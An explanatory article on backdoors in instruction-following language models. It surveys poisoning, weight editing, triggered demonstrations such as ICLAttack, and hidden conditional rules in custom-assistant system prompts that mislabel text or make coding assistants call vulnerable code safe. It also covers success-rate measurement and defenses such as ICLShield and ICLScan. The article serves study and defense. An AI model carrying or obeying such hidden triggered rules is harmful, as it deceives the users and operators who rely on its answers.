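# Backdoors in instruction-following language models

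## What a backdoor is, and what instruction-following adds

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met and behave normally otherwise. The misbehavior the attacker wants is called the target behavior. Backdoors are a security problem that matters because few people build the models they use. They download a model from a public repository, train it further on data that strangers wrote, or use an assistant that someone else configured. They may test the model, but tests on ordinary inputs reveal little about a rule that those inputs don't trigger.

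*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model is trained to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, a two-word phrase is placed before the question and the answer is changed to agree with the user. The trained model corrects a user who thinks that Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees if the phrase comes first. To find the phrase by testing, an auditor would have to guess it, and an attacker could build it from about fifty thousand tokens (the word-pieces into which software cuts text) in the model's vocabulary.

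Researchers first planted such rules in classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to work by Geigel in 2013. In the best-known early case, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

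### The definition

Write x for everything the model reads before it responds, A(x) for the response of the clean model, and B(x) for the response the attacker wants. Let g be a function that returns 1 if the trigger condition holds for x and 0 if it does not. The backdoored model M then behaves as follows:

M(x) = A(x) when g(x) = 0

M(x) = B(x) when g(x) = 1

Gu and colleagues already used a yes-or-no function of this kind, with a class label in place of B(x). A language model outputs text, so a label is not enough. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) therefore treats B as a second language model, whose behavior replaces that of the first when the condition holds. B(x) can then be a full and fluent answer to the user's question that contains one false claim. Because language models also generate text partly at random, the two equations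 describe an ideal, and experiments report how often they hold.

The behavior B need not be harmful in itself. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) defines a backdoor by the conditional redirection of behavior. A model that insults everybody is bad but not backdoored, because its insults are unconditional, and anyone who tries it will quickly notice them.

The literature usually defines g too narrowly, by writing a triggered input as "x plus t", where t is text that the attacker inserts. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models in which g(x) = 1 when the input reaches a certain number of tokens, whatever the tokens are, so the attacker doesn't insert anything. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also allow for this with what they call an identity trigger, where the attacker leaves the test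 input unchanged and relies on a property it already has, such as its topic. Even this broader definition does not easily cover a backdoor mentioned in *You Are the Trigger*, which activates when somebody fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning is not a property of x.

### What a chat model reads

A chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains how a conversation becomes such a sequence. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages hold directives on how the model should act, user messages hold what the person typed, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. A program called the chat template joins these messages into one text and adds control tokens that mark whose turn it is. The text usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's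 turn, because without one the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Two models trained from the same base can need different markers, and a model given the wrong ones performs much worse. The template is therefore distributed with the model. It is stored in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*.

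The operator of an application writes the system prompt (also called the system message) once, and the software puts it at the start of every conversation. The input may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task, in the system prompt or in a user message.

Three abilities make this arrangement useful. The first, following instructions, comes from instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on many different instructions, each paired with a suitable response, until it can also follow instructions it wasn't trained on. The second, in-context learning, lets the model pick up from demonstrations in the prompt how to treat a query, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) write this prompt as an optional instruction, followed by k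 demonstrations and the query. The third, chain of thought, is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model builds each step on the ones it has already written, so a wrong step can carry through to the answer.

These abilities can make the attacker's job easier. Gu and colleagues explained their classifier backdoor by imagining two networks side by side, one to do the task and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The user fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to train the detector into the weights of the first. An instruction-following model already has much of this detector. It can detect whether a message is about politics, and it can follow an instruction of the form "if this, then that". An attacker who can put such an instruction in the model's input may not have to train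 anything.

The model also has no separate inlet for commands. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. The control tokens indicate who is speaking, and training teaches the model to give weight to that, but they are tokens in the same sequence as the rest. Any part of the input can therefore supply a condition or a rule:

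- A system prompt can state a conditional rule outright. It can also serve as the trigger, if somebody has trained the model to react to what one of its fields contains.
- Demonstrations can convey a rule without stating it, when the examples that share some feature all have the attacker's answer.
- User turns are the usual home of triggers, from a single odd word to a topic or a style of writing. An attacker can also spread the pieces over several turns, so that no one message looks suspicious.
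- Assistant turns, including written reasoning, feed back into the input, so a corrupted step early on can steer what comes after it.
- The chat template writes the final text, and whoever alters that program can add a rule that appears in none of the messages.

Length is a property of the whole sequence rather than of any one of these parts. A model can react to it because transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have to encode the position of every token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

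### Where the rule can be stored

An attacker can keep the rule in three places. One is text in the prompt. This prompt-side backdoor leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the rule lasts only as long as the text stays in the input. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes this type of attack as comparatively limited in its effect, but as needing far fewer resources than training because there is no dataset to poison or model to retrain. A defender who can read the complete input can at least read the rule, which isn't possible when the rule is kept in either of the other two places.

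The second place is weights that the attacker has changed through training. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual scheme. The training set combines ordinary instruction-response pairs with poisoned pairs, which match a triggered prompt with the response the attacker wants. Training lowers two losses (measures of error) together. One preserves behavior on the clean pairs, the other enforces the target behavior on the poisoned pairs, and a factor λ sets the strength of the backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ, but one who only contributes data to someone else's training run has to rely on the number and wording of the poisoned examples. Fendley and colleagues call the first case model poisoning and the second data poisoning, and note that papers often use "poisoning" for both.

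Third, the attacker can edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues let their attacker set parameters by hand in 2017, but practical methods for language models came later, from research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which the attacker uses a handful of samples to find the internal modules that process the trigger and alter their weights so that the trigger produces the response the attacker wants. The same paper reports that an edited model may begin by agreeing to a harmful request and then refuse, which is a weakness of the method. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), the editor is a general-purpose language model. It must produce the changes from the weights and a description of the wanted behavior, without seeing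 task examples, running the target model or computing gradients, the quantities that guide ordinary training.

Several of the attacks in the later sections still reach the model as training data, the oldest route. Their novelty is in the form of the trigger or the rule. For example, the length trigger of Wen and colleagues is an unusual condition, but the attacker delivers it by contributing poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set, as few as 90 in their experiments, and has no control over the training procedure or access to the weights.

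Surveys of backdoor attacks differ in scope. Fendley and colleagues exclude attacks on models that have already finished training, which rules out all prompt-side backdoors, while Zhao and colleagues include these as a separate class called "no fine-tuning" attacks. Claims about how many backdoor attacks work in a certain way therefore depend on which scope is used.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

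Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are both attacks at run time. In a jailbreak, which NIST classes as a direct prompting attack, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce output its developer has restricted. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that an application later feeds to the model on behalf of an innocent user.

A backdoor, unlike a jailbreak, is in place before the conversation begins. Somebody has put a rule into the model's weights or into standing text such as the system prompt, and the rule has no effect until the trigger appears, whether it comes from the attacker or from a user who knows nothing about it. Deleting everything an attacker has written in the current conversation removes a jailbreak but leaves a backdoor in place for the next person. The two can overlap, since an attacker may design a backdoor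 to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. The trigger then works like a password, and typing it would have no effect on a clean copy of the model.

The line between backdoors and prompt injection is less sharp, because a prompt-side backdoor is also text that somebody has slipped into the input. It differs in that it acts only under a certain condition and usually comes with a component the user has adopted, such as a custom assistant. If a retrieved web page instructs the model to misreport prices whenever the user asks about one company, both terms apply. The industry uses "prompt injection" even more broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), which covers the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, describes it as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that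 changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. Under that description, typing a backdoor's trigger is also prompt injection. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), the same list has separate entries for supply chain risks and for data and model poisoning, and a single backdoor could fall under both of these as well as prompt injection.

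### Measuring a backdoor

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the target behavior appears. For a classifier, researchers can count labels. For free text, they have to decide what counts as success. Fendley and colleagues allow for a scoring function that gives each response a value between 0 and 1, with the scores averaged over the test set. The result depends on the scorer, so success rates of 90% in two papers may measure different things.

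Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. This means accuracy when answers are right or wrong, and some other measure of quality otherwise. False activation occurs when the target behavior appears without the trigger. It needs a separate test because good average performance can hide it. Khilar notes that training that installs one trigger plausibly makes near-variants work too, and an ordinary test set contains few near-variants.

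A high success rate can also have little to do with the backdoor, because the model may already have done what the attacker wants on some of the test inputs before it was attacked. *BITE* (2022), a study of text classifiers, dealt with part of this by counting only inputs whose true label was not the target label. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, went further and ran the same triggered test set through a model trained only on clean data. They called the gap between the two models' success rates the attack success rate difference.

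The correction was large for some triggers. On a standard sentiment dataset with BERT, a small language model of that period, a trigger of fixed inserted text scored 100% on the poisoned model and 8.92% on the clean one. A sentence-structure trigger scored 98.18% and 25.46%, and a biblical-style trigger scored 94.70% and 79.98%, a difference of less than 15 points. Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the high scores on clean models. Rewriting a sentence in another style sometimes made it too strange for the classifier, and sometimes changed its meaning so that the "wrong" label was right. These were classifiers from 2022, but the problem is likely to be worse with chat models, because their attackers often aim for things that a clean model does anyway, such as refusing a request or agreeing with the user.

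Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to recommend a certain insurer whenever a question mentions mountains. A tester asks the untouched model and the backdoored one the same questions.

| Test | Untouched model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the insurer, 200 questions that mention mountains | 30 (15%) | 176 (88%) |
| Recommends the insurer, 200 questions that do not | 8 (4%) | 14 (7%) |
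| Correct answers on a general test without the trigger | 82% | 81% |

The attack success rate is 88%. The untouched model already recommends the insurer in 15% of the triggered cases, perhaps because people who ask about mountains often ask about insurance, so the attack adds 73 points. It could have added at most 85, so a small difference can also mean that the untouched model's rate was already high. False activation is 7%, up from 4% before the attack, and clean performance has dropped by one point. For a prompt-side backdoor, the calculation is the same, but the baseline is the same model without the planted text.

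Subtracting the untouched model's rate does not prove that the trigger matters. If the backdoored model had instead recommended the insurer in 170 of the 200 questions without mountains, the success rate would still be 88% and the difference would still be 73 points. But the model would recommend the insurer 85% of the time without the trigger, and mentioning mountains would add only 3 points.

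## Backdoors carried by worked examples in the prompt

The demonstrations in a prompt can carry a backdoor even when all their labels are correct. For example, an application might sort restaurant reviews using a prompt that contains six labeled reviews, three positive and three negative, followed by a user's review for the model to label. An attacker who can edit the prompt adds a harmless sentence, "I went on a Tuesday", to the end of two of the negative reviews and changes nothing else.

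The model computes how probable each label is as the next word. If the demonstrations are (x₁, y₁) to (x₆, y₆) and the new review is x, the application picks the label y with the highest value of

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₆, y₆, x)

The attack needs no training, because this probability depends on all the text before the gap, including any regularity in the demonstrations. The original prompt had one regularity, that unpleasant reviews are negative. The edited prompt adds a second, that reviews mentioning Tuesday are negative. When a new review doesn't mention Tuesday, only the first applies and the model answers normally. When a review praises the food and mentions going on a Tuesday, the two regularities imply different labels, and the prompt has no positive review mentioning Tuesday to show which label is correct. The attack succeeds if the model follows the second regularity.

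### ICLAttack

In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this method under the name ICLAttack. Earlier attacks on demonstrations, such as the one in *DecodingTrust* (2023), gave the altered examples the attacker's label, which a person reading the prompt could spot as a mistake. ICLAttack leaves the labels correct and puts the trigger only in examples that already belong to the target class.

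The attacker must control the demonstrations, while users only submit queries. Zhao and colleagues imagine a spam filter run by a third party, but anyone with full control of that service could change its answers directly. The attack makes more sense where the operator takes demonstrations from elsewhere, as can happen with the agent systems and shared prompt templates that Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) mention in *ICLShield*.

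The experiments covered classifying film reviews by sentiment (the SST-2 dataset), detecting offensive posts, and sorting news by topic. The prompts held ten to twelve demonstrations, four to six of which carried the trigger. The models were open models from 2021 to 2023, with 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters. On film reviews, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT gave the attacker's label to 99.8% of triggered reviews that belonged to the other class. Its accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 91.3%, compared with 91.2% when the demonstrations were unaltered. The attack had a success rate of 86.6% on the largest model, Falcon-180B.

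As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues also tested OPT-6.7B with the trigger in the query but not in the examples. The model gave the attacker's label only 2.6% of the time, so nearly all of the effect came from the altered examples.

A second version of the attack changes the words that introduce the label instead of the reviews. In the restaurant prompt, "It was" might become "This sentence was" in some of the negative examples and again after the user's review. Success rates were similar, at 94.6% to 100% on film reviews for OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters. This version needs no trigger in the user's text, but somebody has to decide when to switch the wording around it. If the new wording is always used, the application labels nearly every review negative, and its operator will soon notice.

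The number of altered examples made a large difference. With more than four, the success rate for the added sentence stayed above 90% on film reviews. A twelve-example prompt has perhaps six negative reviews, so the added sentence has to appear in most of them to reach that rate. The change of wording worked more than 80% of the time even with few altered examples.

The trigger's position within each text mattered even more. Zhao and colleagues normally put the trigger sentence at the end of both the demonstrations and the query. When they moved it to the start, the attack's success rate on OPT-6.7B fell from 99.8% to 36.2%, and when they placed it at random positions, the rate fell to 19.8%. Four other OPT models showed the same pattern. A single rare word at the end was less effective than a sentence, with success rates between 23% and 85%.

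### When the user writes the prompt

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the reverse arrangement, in which the attacker supplies the model and the user writes the prompt. The backdoor therefore has to be in the weights.

Putting a backdoor in a language model that learns from demonstrations is harder than putting one in a classifier, because the user chooses the demonstrations, the wording around them and the label words. Suppose the attacker trains the model to answer "Negative" when it sees the trigger. One user asks whether a review is good or bad, another asks for a rating of zero or five stars, and a third asks "Should I recommend the movie?" The backdoor has to make the model answer "bad", "0" and "No" respectively, so linking the trigger to one word isn't enough. The backdoor also has to stay inactive when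 the user sets a different task, and the training must not damage the model's ability to learn such tasks from demonstrations.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, all in one prompt format. They minimized

prediction error on the mixture + λ‖θ̂ − θ‖

where θ is the original set of weights, θ̂ the new one, and λ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original. Without the penalty, the backdoor often failed under formats it had not met in training. The table gives success rates under such unfamiliar formats, with the rate for the same model before the attack in brackets.

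| Target task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| News topic | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |
| Type of question | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |

The largest model had the highest attack success rate on three of the four tasks, but not on news topics. For sentiment, Kandpal and colleagues tried twelve unfamiliar prompts, and the largest model's attack success rate exceeded 90% on every one. Prompts with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher attack success rates. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate is therefore likely to pick one on which the backdoor works well.

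The attack also affected other tasks. In the largest model, the sentiment backdoor cut the German-English translation score from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. In some cases, the backdoor was easy to remove. After 500 steps of further training on published books, the attack's success rate on a 2.7-billion-parameter model fell from 97% to 6%, the same as before the attack. But training on Wikipedia text left the rate at 37% and lowered accuracy below that of the original model.

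Users who can only send text to a model through an API can't retrain it. Kandpal and colleagues found that such users could weaken the backdoor by adding the trigger to their own demonstrations and keeping the correct labels. The trigger then appears with every label, rather than with only one as in ICLAttack, so the demonstrations are evidence that it is irrelevant. The remedy worked less well on larger models, and it requires the user to know the trigger.

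### Why altered demonstrations work

Zhao and colleagues explain their attack by analogy: the model sees the trigger beside the target label in the demonstrations and repeats the association. Ren and colleagues give a more formal account. They build on the idea that in-context learning is a kind of inference, in which the model works out from the demonstrations what task, or "latent concept", connects the inputs with the labels. Their dual-learning hypothesis is that altered demonstrations lead the model to infer two concepts at once: the real task, θ₁, and the attack, θ₂. Its answer is then a weighted mixture of what the two would produce:

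P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, θ₁) P(θ₁ | S, x) + P(y | x, θ₂) P(θ₂ | S, x)

Here S stands for the demonstrations. Ren and colleagues assume that on a triggered input θ₁ always gives the correct label and θ₂ always gives the attacker's. They derive an upper limit on the probability of success, which is 1 / (1 + R), where

R = P(θ₁ | S) / P(θ₂ | S)

This "concept preference ratio" is proportional to

(prior ratio) × aᵐ × cⁿ

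The prior ratio is how much more plausible the task is than the attack before the model sees any examples. The prompt contains m altered examples and n clean ones. For each altered example, a is the probability of its label under the task divided by the probability of that label under the attack, and c is the same ratio for a clean example.

Suppose the prior ratio for the restaurant prompt is 100, and the attacker has relabeled three positive reviews as negative. Each of these labels has probability 0.1 under the task and 1 under the attack, so a = 0.1. A clean label has probability 0.9 under the task and 0.5 under the attack, which doesn't determine the label when the trigger is absent, so c = 1.8. With three clean examples, R is 100 × 0.1³ × 1.8³, or about 0.58, and the limit on success is 63%. Three more clean examples raise R to about 3.4 and lower the limit to 23%.

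The calculation gives a different result for ICLAttack, where the labels are correct. A negative review labeled negative is probable under both concepts, so a is about 0.9 and the altered examples hardly change R. With the other numbers as before, the limit on success is about 0.2%, but Zhao and colleagues measured rates above 90%. A much lower prior ratio could explain the difference. The success rate could also rise with the number of altered examples because each replaces a clean one, but neither paper separates these effects.

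The effect of position is also hard to explain this way. If the model had inferred the rule "reviews containing this sentence are negative", the sentence should work at the start of a review as well as at the end. A simpler mechanism fits better, in which the model finds earlier words that match those just before the missing label and repeats the label that followed them. Both versions of ICLAttack put the trigger just before the label. A sample prompt that Zhao and colleagues print may make such copying even easier, because the altered negative review has the label "bad" while an unaltered one has "negative". If the same held throughout the experiments, the trigger was paired with a particular word as well as a class. By contrast, Kandpal and colleagues placed their trigger at random positions and still got high success rates, perhaps because training had taught the model to recognize it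 anywhere.

To test their hypothesis that the model infers two concepts, Ren and colleagues replaced the demonstrations given to OPT-1.3B with written instructions, one describing the task and one stating the trigger rule, and got similar distributions of answers. This result is compatible with the hypothesis, but copying could also produce similar answers. Their proof also treats the weights of the two concepts as independent, which can't be right if there are only two, because one weight can rise only when the other falls.

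### Defending with more examples, and detecting with them

The formula suggests adding clean examples as a defense, since this increases n. ICLShield, the method in Ren and colleagues' paper, picks half of them for their similarity to the suspect examples and the other half because the model assigns their correct labels the highest probability. It then appends the clean examples to the prompt and leaves the suspect ones in place.

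The table shows results for the added-sentence attack on film reviews. The first column of figures gives Zhao and colleagues' original success rates, and the other columns come from Ren and colleagues, who reran the attack.

| Model | Original success rate | Repeated, no defense | Repeated, with ICLShield | Clean accuracy, before and after defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.9% | 33.7% | 18.3% | 77.4%, 72.7% |
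| GPT-J-6B | 98.4% | 71.7% | 19.6% | 89.8%, 83.1% |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 30.4% | 91.3%, 86.3% |
| OPT-66B | 98.2% | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6%, 68.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | not tested | 93.3% | 33.1% | 92.6%, 93.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | not tested | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7%, 94.4% |

The first two rows suggest that the attack is less reliable than the original figures imply. Zhao and colleagues list its sensitivity to the choice of demonstrations as a limitation.

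ICLShield lowered the attack success rate on every model, but it often reduced clean accuracy too, by between 5.5 and 17.2 points for four models on news topics. Adding clean examples helped more than selecting them carefully. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, ICLShield reduced the success rate from 92.2% to 36.0%, and randomly chosen examples did only about nine points worse. Six added examples were enough for most of the benefit.

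*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, by Mo, Xu and colleagues, describes an earlier defense that also adds clean, task-relevant examples. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on OPT-6.7B, the attack's success rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. ICLShield later reduced it to 30.4%. Both defenses need a pool of trusted, labeled examples, and a defender who has such a pool and can edit the whole prompt could discard the suspect demonstrations instead.

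Demonstrations can also help detect a backdoor in a model's weights. *ICLScan* (NeurIPS 2025) uses the finding that a model with one backdoor learns a second one unusually easily. The tester writes a prompt in which a small share of the demonstrations pair a new trigger with the target behavior, sends several queries through the API, and measures how often the new trigger works. If the rate exceeds a set threshold, the tester classifies the model as backdoored. The paper reports near-perfect precision and recall, and the method also applies to models that generate free text.

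The demonstrations have to show the target behavior, so the tester needs some idea of what the attacker wants. The share of altered examples also matters, because ICLAttack reached success rates above 90% on models with no backdoor when a third to a half of the examples carried the trigger.

### Other tasks and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from classification, and the results for free text are weaker. Ren and colleagues used altered demonstrations to make models refuse requests that contained a trigger. GPT-Neo-1.3B refused 90.5% of the triggered requests but also 71.5% of those without the trigger, so the trigger added only 19 percentage points. When the aim was a negative tone, success rates on four models ranged from 5.5% to 36%.

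Attackers may gain more when the model writes code. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes an attack by Liu and colleagues on agents that control physical devices. A few poisoned demonstrations cause the language model to write faulty programs for the device when particular words and visual cues are present. To make the demonstrations harder to notice, the attackers repeatedly have one language model judge them and another revise them.

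The attack has also worked poorly on stronger models. When Ren and colleagues tried ICLAttack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o without any defense, the success rate was about 7% on film reviews and between 5.6% and 11.8% on news topics. Some of these successes must be ordinary errors, since GPT-3.5 also mislabeled 4.7% of the reviews that had no trigger. Zhao and colleagues reported a 92.7% success rate on GPT-4 for a summarization task, but in that test they changed the labels and added biased instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

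The newest models in these classification tests, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-8B, date from 2024. *Critical-CoT* (2026) still treats poisoned demonstrations as a threat, though the demonstrations it defends against contain reasoning steps.

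## Hidden conditional rules in system prompts and custom assistants

Altered examples work poorly on stronger models, but an attacker who can write part of the prompt may not need them, because the attacker can state the rule directly. In the restaurant application, the system prompt would tell the model to label reviews by sentiment and then add that any review mentioning Tuesday is negative. This is the simplest prompt-side backdoor, and it requires no model training and little skill. The model follows the extra sentence for the same reason it follows the rest of the prompt.

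### The builder as attacker

Zhang, Li and colleagues designed the attack in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) for custom assistants such as OpenAI's GPTs, which anyone can build by describing a task in ordinary language. OpenAI said that users had created more than three million GPTs. The attacker builds such an assistant, and the victim is a company that connects the assistant to its own application. The attacker controls only the assistant's instructions, not the model's weights or training.

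The victim has reason to trust the assistant because a reputable vendor supplies the model and the builder has written no code. The victim also can't read the instructions, because the platform hides them to protect the builder's work. OpenAI reviews GPTs before publication, but according to Zhang and colleagues, existing checks mainly look for harmful content, and a rule that mislabels restaurant reviews contains none.

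The platform also hides users' conversations from the builder, which makes some triggers less useful. Somebody has to put an odd-word trigger in the input, which is practical for a spammer who has built a spam filter and can add the word to his own messages. Ordinary users set off a topic trigger without knowing it.

Other studies make different assumptions about who can read the prompt. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) assumes that neither the user nor the company deploying the model can see it. *SPECTRE* (Pham and Le, 2025) considers prompts that people download from public marketplaces, where the victim could inspect the full text.

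### Triggers by word, sentence structure and meaning

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of the rule. The word version requires the model to give the attacker's label if the input contains a certain nonsense word, which they placed at the start of each test input. The syntax version applies to sentences that open with a subordinate clause, such as "when we lose this game, we feel upset", and they used a paraphrasing program to rewrite the test inputs into that form.

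The semantic version of the attack uses the input's topic as the trigger, so the input doesn't need to be altered. For example, the assistant classifies the sentiment of news stories but labels every story about world affairs negative. Because this requires two classifications, the prompt tells the model to identify the topic first and then the sentiment. Zhang and colleagues also excluded demonstrations that contradicted the rule.

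The tests used five classification datasets and six models from 2023 and 2024, three open (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B) and three commercial (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku). The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates in each group, in percent, across all target labels and trigger topics tried.

| Dataset | Word, open | Word, commercial | Syntax, open | Syntax, commercial | Meaning, open | Meaning, commercial |
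|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82–100 | 100 | 76–97 | 92–98 | not tested | not tested |
| Text messages (spam or not) | 100 | 100 | 61–100 | 93–100 | 49–96 | 59–97 |
| News topics | 69–100 | 98–100 | 72–97 | 94–100 | 60–99 | 72–100 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 57–90 | 98–100 | 38–83 | 77–97 | 89–100 | 92–100 |
| Product reviews | 29–92 | 94–100 | 64–93 | 91–95 | 48–88 | 82–100 |

Zhang and colleagues used the chance of guessing the target label as the baseline for these rates. For the word and syntax rules, that chance ranges from 7% on encyclopedia entries, which have fourteen classes, to 50% on film reviews and text messages. For the meaning rule it is always 50%, because the answer is either positive or negative. GPT-4's 59% on text messages therefore indicates almost no effect. Legitimate messages were the trigger there, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were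 poor at telling them from spam.

The rule usually reduced clean performance only slightly, but there were exceptions. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on text messages fell from 94.3% to 83.5% under one word rule and to 75.5% under one syntax rule. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same dataset fell from 89.0% to 62.5% under a meaning rule. An operator who had first tested a prompt without the rule would notice losses of this size.

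The word rule's position in the prompt also affected how often it was followed. On product reviews, GPT-4 followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it came before the demonstrations and 59.5% when it came after them. Altered demonstrations weakened the rule's effect on several models instead of reinforcing it. When two of the eight examples were altered, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 99.2% to 47.8%.

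### Free text, code and newer models

Zhang and colleagues also tested the word rule on tasks where the normal answer isn't a label. The target output was a fixed refusal sentence for translation and summarization, and a fixed number for school mathematics. Each of the six models produced the refusal in at least 99.5% of triggered translations. In summarization, the commercial models produced it every time and the open models 27.5% to 62.5% of the time. In mathematics, the commercial models gave the fixed number 86.5% to 94.0% of the time and the open models 8.5% to 51.0%. Models without the rule never produced the target output in these tests.

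They then added a similar rule to the published prompt of a real GPT, a general writing assistant, but did not release the modified version. It refused 85% of summarization requests that contained the trigger, and the quality of its other summaries hardly changed. But a fixed refusal is still easy to ask for, and these results don't establish that a hidden rule can produce a subtly slanted essay.

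In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to open-ended work by testing hidden rules in programming assistants. They ran the tests between December 2025 and March 2026 on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. Zhang and colleagues' plain word rule made the models call vulnerable code safe in 97.2% of triggered cases on average, and a rule of the same kind made them put a link to a fake software site into code comments in 94.5%. When the trigger appeared without the rule, the target behavior occurred in at most 7.5% of cases, so the rule was responsible. The test sets were small, with 47 and 72 code samples.

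A harder task was to write a working program with a security flaw. The best average success rates were 88.7% for one type of flaw and 57.5% for another, both with rules that an automated procedure had reworded.

A prompt can also make a model fail on chosen questions without stating any rule. Pham and Le searched by trial and error for wording, including small typing errors, that would make a model answer one question wrongly and others correctly. They tested each prompt on 100 new paraphrases of the target question and 1,000 unrelated questions. On LLaMA2-13B, the score for the target question was 32.7 out of 100, compared with 96.5 under an ordinary handwritten prompt. The score for unrelated questions also fell, from 85.0 to 66.8. The published version, *PARASITE* (2026), reports reductions of up to 70% on targeted questions with minimal loss elsewhere, in tests that included GPT-4o-mini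 and GPT-3.5.

### Does better instruction-following make the attack easier?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more susceptible to hidden conditional rules because they follow instructions better. Legitimate prompts are full of conditional rules, such as "if the customer asks about refunds, give the refund policy," so a malicious rule can't be identified by its form alone. Training that makes a model follow conditional rules more reliably will also make it follow an attacker's rules more reliably.

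The paper's most direct evidence is a comparison on film reviews. When the prompt had altered examples but no stated rule, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to 47.4% of triggered reviews, about what guessing would produce. When the prompt also stated the rule, it gave that label to all of them. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from giving it an instruction it could follow.

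An attacker who hides a rule in a long prompt benefits when the model follows instructions reliably in long prompts. When Zhang and colleagues put the rule in a prompt of 1,084 words instead of 61, the attack's success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.3% on LLaMA2 and from 99.8% to 80.6% on GPT-3.5, but stayed above 99% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku.

These results don't isolate the effect of instruction-following. The triggered model has to notice the condition, remember the rule and let it override the ordinary task, and stronger models are probably better at the first two as well. The failure on legitimate text messages came from not noticing the condition. Zhang and colleagues compared six models that differ in many ways, and a cleaner test would vary only the instruction tuning of a single model. Even among those six, the order isn't consistent, since Mixtral did worse than the smaller Mistral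 with the word rule on product reviews.

The newer results are also evidence against a simple rule that stronger models are more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues tested their reworded rules on vulnerable code in four programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the code safe in only 4.8% to 21.1% of triggered cases, compared with 54.8% to 84.2% for GPT-5.4. Yet Claude's accuracy on the ordinary task was higher than GPT-5.4's in one language and within about eleven points in the others. Something besides general ability must explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't show what it is.

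### When the rule comes from a trusted position

Developers now train models to rank their sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the aim as prioritizing the most trusted instructions. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's order, from highest priority to lowest: system messages from the model's provider, developer messages from whoever builds the application, user messages, and the output of tools such as web search.

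They define the policy with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, starting from the most trusted. The allowed set shrinks at each level:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

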